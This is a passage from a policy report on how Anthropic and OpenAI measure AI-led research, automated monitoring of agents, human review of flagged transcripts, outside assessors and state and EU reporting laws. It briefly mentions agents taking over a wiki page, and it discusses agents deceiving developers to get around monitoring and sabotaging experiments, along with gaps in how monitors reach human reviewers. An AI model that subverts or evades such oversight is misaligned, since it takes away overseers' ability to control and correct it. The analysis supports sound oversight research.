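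Those three numbers imply that the total fell by only about 2%. If OpenAI had published only the Astra figure, readers would have seen a dramatic slowdown, even though researchers had mostly moved to other models. Delegation statistics could be misleading in the same way if a company reported less AI work on one restricted project while its agents kept working elsewhere. OpenAI decided on these restrictions case by case, and neither company's report gives a threshold for any published statistic at which the company would slow down.

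A company reporting voluntarily also chooses what to leave out. According to Fortune (2026), evidence emerged days before OpenAI published its figures that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's report, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute, covers AI's part in research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. It uses Epoch AI's automation levels, but with a task list of Anthropic's own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company built its "R&D automation index":

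1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from them.
2. It arranged these in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific types of task.
3. Claude investigated how the company carries out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

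By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August (level 4) and at least collaborated on more than 90% (level 3 or higher). It did none of the work autonomously. In February, Claude led under 1% of the work.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, partly because it measures the share of work above a threshold. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or higher and 26% is at level 4, so roughly two-thirds must be at level 3. If all the work Claude now leads was at level 3 in February, then a quarter of the work moved up one level, and the average level rose by about a quarter of a point. The next rise could look just as large, because so much work is now one level below the threshold.

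People are already extrapolating the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection could be right, but it assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to delegate as the first quarter were, which is doubtful if companies delegate the easiest tasks first.

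The percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks. If Claude led 26 of 100 types of task, and those 26 took up 5% of the staff's time before AI, then "26%" and "5%" would both correctly describe its share. For oversight, weighting tasks by the harm a mistake could do might be the most useful.

### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

The most obvious objection to the index is that Claude rated its own maker's work and its own contribution to that work. One Claude model investigated the tasks and another rated them, which guards against some careless errors. But two Claude models are likely to miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between Claude and an outsider.

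It isn't obvious which way the errors would run. Agents leave detailed logs, while a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea may leave no trace, so written records probably make AI's share look too large. A judge might also mistake an employee's one-line approval for real supervision and choose level 4 where a stricter rater would choose level 5. If the judge rated one in ten collaborative tasks a level too high and made no errors in the other direction, about 7 of the 26 percentage points would be wrong.

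In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed Korean summary of the report, Park (2026) writes that an outside check of the index would need a method that companies share and a test of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Another fairly cheap start would be to have people rate a few hundred of the tasks. Anthropic has said that it plans to give embedded assessors from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and that the assessors will monitor measures like these.

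### The flagged transcripts that reach a person

Anthropic's oversight figures are about monitoring by AI and what happens after it. According to Park, about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform alone, and monitoring "coverage" was 100% in August. This means that every agent action in scope passes through an automated monitor. It doesn't measure how much of the work people review.

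One set of monitors checks actions before agents carry them out and can block or change them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about 0.002% of them (roughly one in 47,000). That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in the month. Outsiders can learn little from this figure, or from a count of subversion incidents, without knowing what share of misbehaviour the monitors catch.

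A second set of monitors later reads transcripts of what agents did. Every week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

50 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

People therefore read very few of the transcripts that the monitors flag, and whether they find the serious problems depends almost entirely on how well the automated ranking works. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contained a serious problem. With a perfect ranking, all 50 transcripts that reached a person would contain one, and the reviewers would still miss the other 50 that week. If the ranking were no better than chance, they would find about one serious problem every 20 weeks.

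The ratio is not the share of Anthropic's AI work that people review. Engineers read some of what their agents produce as part of their jobs, and the 50 does not include that reading. The denominator also covers only the agent activity that the monitors flag, which is one or two pieces in every thousand. If "activity" here means transcripts, there would be 50 to 100 million of them a week, and a person would review about one in every one to two million through this process.

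The ratio also doesn't show that 50 reviews are too few. Most of the flags may be false alarms, and automated systems examine the transcripts that people don't review. People could check a random sample of the lower-ranked transcripts, but a small sample would leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers read an extra 50 a week for a year and found nothing serious in those 2,600, the true rate of serious cases could still be as high as about one in 870 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, there would be around 115 serious cases every week among the transcripts that no person reads.

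### The share of computing that goes to safety

Anthropic's third measure is how it divides its computing power. From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety research received 6% of the computing used for all AI research and development, and 12% of the computing used for AI research and development that AI led. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it included the measure because computing is among the easiest inputs to verify.

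The share of computing spent on safety research isn't necessarily a good measure of effort, even though it is easy to verify. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. The share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If safety work used 6 units out of 100 and everything else used 94, halving everything else for a week would raise the safety share from 6% to about 11% without any extra safety experiments. One week is also a short sample for a company whose computing use depends on when it starts and stops large training runs. Even with a year of figures, an outsider would need to know how the company defines "safety research" to interpret them.

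### Why nobody can compare the two companies

The figures in these reports don't show which company delegates more work to AI or which monitors its agents more closely.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amount delegated | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development |
| Taken from Epoch AI | Categories of task | Automation levels |
| Judged by | An AI classifier (task success) | Claude (automation level) |
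| Human involvement | At least one intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | About 50 flagged transcripts a week go to a person |
| Automated monitoring | No figure | 100% coverage; about 0.002% of actions blocked |
| Safety's share of computing | No figure | 6% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on Epoch AI's work, but they used different parts of it. If OpenAI also rated its tasks on the automation scale and Anthropic also published how long its agents run, readers could compare the companies on at least two measures. Those comparisons might still mislead if one company's agents were faster or its judge gave higher ratings to similar work.

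OpenAI and Anthropic also define success differently. Anthropic reported in June that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its judge counted a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in. If agents completed 80 of 100 tasks but needed corrections on 45 of those 80, the success rate would be 80% under OpenAI's definition and 35% under Anthropic's.

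### Redwood Research on the fourfold productivity claim

Months before these reports, a dispute over one number showed how much definitions matter. Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, which referred to a staff survey in which AI appeared to make employees about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argued that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what this meant.

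The post sets out several things it could mean. "Serial labour acceleration" is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, to make up for losing AI. "Parallel labour acceleration" is how many times more staff of similar skill the company would need instead. A given multiple of parallel acceleration is worth much less than the same multiple of serial acceleration, because extra people don't make each step faster. "Current work acceleration" is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The last measure is the fraction of the work that AI does, which is close to what Anthropic's automation index measures.

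Redwood Research considers this fraction hard to convert into a speed-up, partly because of human review. For example, AI might do nine hours' worth of a job that used to take a researcher ten. If the researcher spends one hour on the rest and four hours instructing the agent and checking its work, the job takes five hours and the speed-up is twofold. If the researcher cuts the instructing and checking to one hour, the job takes two hours and the speed-up is fivefold. A rising productivity figure may therefore reflect better AI or less review, and readers can't tell which unless the company also publishes how much people review.

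Redwood Research's own estimate, which it held with low confidence, was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55. It then worked out what each number would imply for the pace of AI progress. In its model, where *L* is the labour acceleration and *C* is the growth in computing for experiments,

speed-up in AI research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

If computing stays the same (C = 1), a fourfold labour acceleration makes research go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and a third to larger training runs, so overall progress would go about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). With a labour acceleration of 1.55, overall progress would go only about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with that range a fourfold labour acceleration would make overall progress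 about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic had argued that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Under Redwood Research's model, a labour acceleration of about 5.3 would be enough. The two may have been using "productivity" differently, and this ambiguity was the point of the complaint. The post calls on Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people spent answering it, and what the company itself believes. It would be better, according to the post, for a third party to run such surveys at several companies.

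The evaluation organisation METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company had based its finding about a model's ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, addressed part of the complaint. It describes a March poll of 130 employees from across the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. This wording excludes the extra, less valuable work that people take on because AI makes it easy. Anthropic said the true gain was probably somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible. The poll measured employees' impressions of their output and did not cover how much of that output anyone had checked.

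Later evidence supports Redwood Research's caution about the survey more than its low estimate of the effect. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's estimate may be higher than Redwood's partly because Anthropic's models had improved since the spring.

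### Updates since September, and other developers

Neither company appears to have updated its September figures by 4 December 2026. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in a business essay a few days after its report, using the same mid-August data. Anthropic has continued to publish estimates of how much AI speeds up its progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. These estimates concern the pace of research, and readers can't use them to work out how much work is delegated or reviewed.

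In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later stage of training that teaches it to write code or act as an assistant. Unlike the September figures, the two companies' loss records are the same type of measurement, but a company could halve its human review without changing its loss.

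Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable report. Google has announced what share of its new code AI writes, and Meta's researchers have described in detail how an automated system reviews low-risk changes. Both disclosures cover the company's software in general, so they do not show how much of the work on new models either company has delegated.

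## Who should see a developer's figures, and who can check them?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which figures they published in September, and most readers could not check them. A developer could instead report in confidence to a government agency, open its records to outside auditors, or send its numbers to an industry body that publishes only averages. The best choice depends partly on the figure, because some would help competitors and others would only embarrass the developer.

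### What companies would resist publishing

Chan and colleagues rate AI use in high-stakes decisions and the distribution of computing power as the most sensitive of their 14 metrics. Disclosing either could help competitors, because records of decisions reveal a company's strategy, and computing figures reveal its resources and how productively it uses them. In 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pretraining, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

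The figures on defects and subversion incidents get a slightly lower rating, largely because they could embarrass the company, though details of incidents might also help attackers. Benchmark results and staff surveys rate low, and companies often publish them to attract customers and recruits. Chan and colleagues warn that a company may still leave out its weak benchmark results.

If developers choose what to publish, they will probably report a lot about what AI can do and little about how well people check it. The September reports fit this pattern, with detailed figures on delegation but none on how much of the delegated work people reviewed.

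Embarrassment is a poor reason to keep a figure secret. If a company disclosed that people had reviewed 40% of its AI-written code changes, the number might embarrass it but would not help a rival train a better model. More sensitive figures can be published as percentages without totals, which tell competitors little. Anthropic, for example, published the share of its computing that went to safety research, even though computing figures are among the most sensitive on the list.

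### Ajeya Cotra's case for publishing

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks public disclosure is probably more useful than confidential reporting to a government body. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises a podcast interview in which she gave her reasons. Instead of AI's share of new code, she would most like to see the fraction of pull requests to a company's internal codebase that AI mostly wrote and AI mostly reviewed. If AI writes 80% of a company's pull requests, this fraction could be anything from 0% to 80%, so the shares that companies already announce only set an upper limit on it.

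Cotra argues that researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and that interpreting them will take open scientific discussion. She says a small agency without enough technical staff might be too slow to understand the evidence and, if it did become alarmed, might struggle to convince the public and policymakers in time. She compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, and asks how governments could have introduced the necessary measures if nobody else had seen the key epidemiological data.

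Outside researchers do use published figures for analysis that the publisher hasn't done. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much more research its staff were getting done. Every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided that new code was as good and as concise as old code. That is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Kwa also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics and that no other person had. Most companies disclose less about the review of their AI-assisted work. Because the figure and the assumptions are public, anyone who doubts the result can redo the calculation.

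In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) extends the argument from companies to the people who evaluate them, calling for outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. This would let developers learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress than its employees do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that was too friendly to the company.

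In the essay, Cotra also questions whether verification should come first. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and that producing more evidence is more urgent. The September figures have a similar problem. An auditor could check every record behind Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, and still disagree with Anthropic about what "leads" means.

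Companies also currently control when they report. Cotra suggests that they publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, instead of when they release a product. The same rule would suit review coverage, since a company that can choose its reporting date can wait for a month when its figures look good.

### The case for an agency with a central bank's powers

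A central bank can require financial institutions to provide information in confidence, which it uses to judge risks to the whole financial system. An AI agency with similar powers could require every developer to report the same figures for the same dates under the same definitions. It would see which company had the lowest review coverage and could ask why. It could also collect details that nobody should publish, such as a full list of the actions that AI agents may take without human approval, because attackers would find them as useful as supervisors would.

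Companies may also keep more honest records if they report in confidence. A company that expects newspapers to publish every defect it records can easily improve its figures by looking for fewer defects. Confidentiality weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the company may also fear the regulator. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much they have automated to avoid government intervention. The agency would therefore need the power to inspect records as well as request figures.

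Cotra's objection about staffing is serious, but a government could address it by hiring or borrowing more technical experts. Her objection about credibility is harder to answer, because the public might not believe an agency that said it was alarmed but refused to explain why.

The pandemic comparison supports combining publication with confidential reporting better than it supports full publication. Health agencies published counts of cases and deaths while keeping patients' records confidential. Developers could likewise publish how much work they delegate and what share of it people review, while giving an agency the details of incidents, permissions and computing use. However, a national case count combines so many patients that it reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, even their combined figures could reveal something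 about individual companies.

### Why averages protect little when few companies report

An industry body could try to keep companies anonymous by collecting their figures and publishing only the average. Cotra raised this possibility but doubted it would work, because there are so few developers that people could guess which company had which figures. The companies themselves could work this out with even less guesswork.

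Suppose that four developers report their review coverage, and the industry body announces an average of 30%. The four figures must add up to 120. A developer whose own coverage is 26% can subtract it and learn that the other three average 31.3%:

(4 × 30 − 26) ÷ 3 ≈ 31.3

If three of the developers pool their figures, they can work out the fourth developer's exactly. Their coverage figures of 26%, 35% and 41% add up to 102, so the fourth must be 18%.

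The same thing can happen without collusion. If two of the four developers publish their coverage, each of the others can calculate the last figure. A new member's coverage can also be calculated from the change in the average. If a fifth developer joins and the average rises from 30% to 32% while the original four figures stay the same, the newcomer's coverage must be 40% (5 × 32 − 120).

Statistical offices have long faced this problem with business surveys, and many use two kinds of rule to address it. The first, a minimum-count rule, blocks publication of any figure that combines fewer than a set number of firms, often three. With only two firms, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A group of four developers would meet a minimum of three, but as the example shows, three of them could still work together to find the fourth's figure. A minimum of five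 would stop the body from publishing anything.

A dominance rule blocks a figure when one or two firms account for too much of the total, for example when the largest two contribute more than 85%. This matters if the industry body pools everyone's work instead of averaging the companies' percentages. Suppose one developer produces 80% of all the AI-written changes, and people reviewed 30% of the pooled changes. The large developer's coverage would be 37.5% if people at the other companies reviewed nothing, and 12.5% if they reviewed everything. An outsider could therefore narrow that developer's coverage to a range of 25 percentage points.

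When a figure fails one of these rules, a statistical office can withhold it or merge the firms into a broader category. Merging AI developers with the rest of the software industry would hide them well, but readers could learn almost nothing about AI developers from the resulting average.

Averages also hide the company that people would most want to know about. Three developers at 35% and one at 15% have the same average as four at 30%. The three could work out that the fourth was far behind, but the public would see only the 30% average.

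A written judgement protects each company's confidentiality better than a combined total, because nobody can subtract one company's share from it. METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each participating company and to combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. Such a report can describe a weakness without naming the company that has it, although competitors may still guess which one it is. But readers depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement and need some assurance that the evaluator saw the real records.

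### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most ambitious outside check of a developer's claims so far is METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying the data also included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

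METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. The estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

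METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. It redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

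Without that table, a reader couldn't tell a well-supported conclusion from a thinly supported one, but the table can't replace the evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Cotra's open scientific discussion would be most useful for this kind of evidence. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public can read that METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration but can't examine the reasoning.

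Mowshowitz also suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. An agency with a central bank's powers would not need a subpoena each time.

### What the outsiders caught

METR's access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

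According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was arguably true but would have given readers the wrong impression. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research automation based on fitting two years of past progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

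An earlier review by METR (2026) found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on a survey of 16 staff. The company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a group of 16, one answer changes the result by about six percentage points. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Reviewers who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the survey's flaws.

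These two cases are encouraging for anyone who wants outsiders to check review coverage. The evaluators could find each error by comparing the published sentence with the underlying material, without having to uncover a lie.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose access to a company's systems and staff is close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR on 15 October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

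Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

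On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but notes that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Under the agreements, each assessor works within an agreed scope.

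| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of the internal risk team | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's rights | Can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

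When figures change quickly, a developer's right to delay publishing them can do as much damage as a right to redact them. The share of Anthropic's research work led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a report published three months late could be far out of date.

The assessors' independence also has limits. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Access is valuable to an organisation that evaluates AI, and a company that grants it voluntarily could presumably decline to renew it. The risk of losing access doesn't seem to have made METR timid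 so far.

Neither company has announced that its assessors will check review coverage. METR's November assessment covered whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much AI had contributed, but an assessor with similar access could also study review. The grounds Anthropic gave for its November redactions would hardly apply to publishing the result, since a coverage percentage wouldn't help anyone build a model faster.

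### What an auditor would need to recompute coverage

EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access. A review statistic is a good candidate for a repeatable test, because two auditors using the same records and definition should get the same number.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that grade how much confidence an audit can provide. Level 1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The highest levels need technical work that nobody has finished.

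Level 2 is probably the first level at which an auditor could reliably recompute a review statistic for a whole company, though the scale was not designed for such statistics. A level 1 auditor might check the arithmetic for one product, using a table the company had prepared. To recompute the company's coverage, an auditor would need the original records of which changes merged, which of them AI wrote, and who approved each one. The auditor would still be trusting the company not to have altered those records. Ruling out alteration would take level 3 or 4.

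An auditor can partly check whether a company's log includes all its software work by comparing the codebase at the start and end of a month. Every difference should match a change in the log. Experimental analyses and management decisions leave no such record, so an auditor would find it much harder to tell whether a company had left some out.

The volume of work is less of an obstacle than it looks, because assessors can check a random sample. Anthropic's main code repository took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September. Six assessors each examining 20 changes a day would see 0.4% of one day's changes. But a random sample of 400, which they could examine in less than four working days, is enough to estimate coverage to within about five percentage points (at 95% confidence). Judging whether the reviews were any good would take longer.

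### How a company could inflate its coverage

A company under pressure to report better numbers has several options that don't involve better review. The hypothetical firm whose staff reviewed 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly outputs had coverage of 40%. Each of these tactics would raise that to 57%:

| Tactic | New calculation | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Call 3,000 unreviewed outputs "experimental" and leave them out | 4,000 ÷ 7,000 | Compare the total with the full log of work |
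| Split 1,000 of the reviewed outputs into five parts each | 8,000 ÷ 14,000 | Track the size of outputs over time |
| Count 1,700 approvals by an AI reviewer as human review | 5,700 ÷ 10,000 | Match each approval to the account that made it |
| Have staff approve another 1,700 outputs without reading them | 5,700 ÷ 10,000 | Examine review times and plant flaws |

The public couldn't run any of these checks from a published percentage. An agency could run the first three if it received the underlying records, and so could an embedded assessor.

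Approvals given without reading the change are the hardest to catch, because the log accurately records that a person approved it. Review times help, since nobody reads a thousand lines of code in ten seconds, but an employee can inflate them by leaving a window open. Planting flaws, as Apollo Research proposes, is more reliable, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will approve the flawed changes too, as long as managers don't warn staff before a test.

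## What must developers report by law, and what would new proposals add?

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires developers to report how much work they delegate to AI or how much of that work people review. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" developers, the companies that train the largest models, and the EU has a code of practice for them. These rules make companies describe risks and how they manage them, mostly in prose. A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would add something close to a measure of how much of the AI's work people review.

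### California's summaries of internal risk

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ..." of their models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

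A developer could comply with a summary that rates the risk as low and doesn't mention how many agents it runs or how many people check their work. The developer also designs its own assessments, and because the law requires only a summary of "any" assessments, a developer that made none in a given quarter would arguably have nothing to summarise.

SB 53 comes closest to addressing human review where it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for disclosures. One company could therefore explain which changes a person must read, while another could write only that it applies appropriate oversight.

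The framework legally binds the company that writes it. A developer that promised in it to have an expert review every change to its training code would have to do so, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. This makes a published promise more valuable to outsiders, but it also gives the company's lawyers a good reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

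Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as one only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report an agent that quietly sabotaged a minor experiment. Chan and colleagues would count every attempt by an AI system to subvert research, successful or not. From January 2027 the office must publish yearly anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and a total could be low largely because SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly.

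The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered in full.

### How California is carrying out its law

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California still has to make basic choices about how SB 53 works in practice, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It also argues that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate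 AI research.

So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries without the logs that an official would need to recompute a figure. The office must provide a way to submit these summaries, and it could easily add an optional question on review coverage to the form. Making the question compulsory would probably take a new law.

The Carnegie report may have more influence than most because one member of its writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

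### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that only Illinois requires. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes another difference, that New York's law covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Neither difference adds a requirement to report statistics on delegation to AI or human review.

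The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) copies much of SB 53 word for word. Developers must send summaries of internal risk to the state's emergency management agency every three months or on another schedule, but the Illinois wording seems to give the agency a say in that schedule. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

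The more important addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

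This audit checks compliance with the law, which leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. If a company promises in its framework that a person approves every change to its training code, an auditor who found 500 unapproved changes would have to report a deviation. If staff had approved all 500 without opening them, the company would have kept its promise as written. If the company had promised nothing about approval, the auditor would have no deviation to report in either case.

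The auditor must also provide "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". As part of that assessment, an auditor could choose to sample changes, recompute review coverage and publish the result. The law doesn't require this, and the developer chooses the auditor.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

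### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". A company that signs it agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it, and to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

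When companies identify risks under the code, they are meant to consider whether a model can automate AI research and how much human oversight it operates under. Both questions relate to delegation, but the answers describe the model and its risks. The code doesn't require a developer to report what share of its own research the model carried out last month, or what share of that work a person read. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research can fall outside them.

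The EU has the largest potential penalties. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines of that size could make companies take a reporting duty seriously, but the EU does not require them to report review coverage.

### Voluntary reporting and the White House accord

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Companies answer mostly open-ended questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. A company could include its review coverage, but none of the questions cover it, and two companies that volunteered a figure could define it differently.

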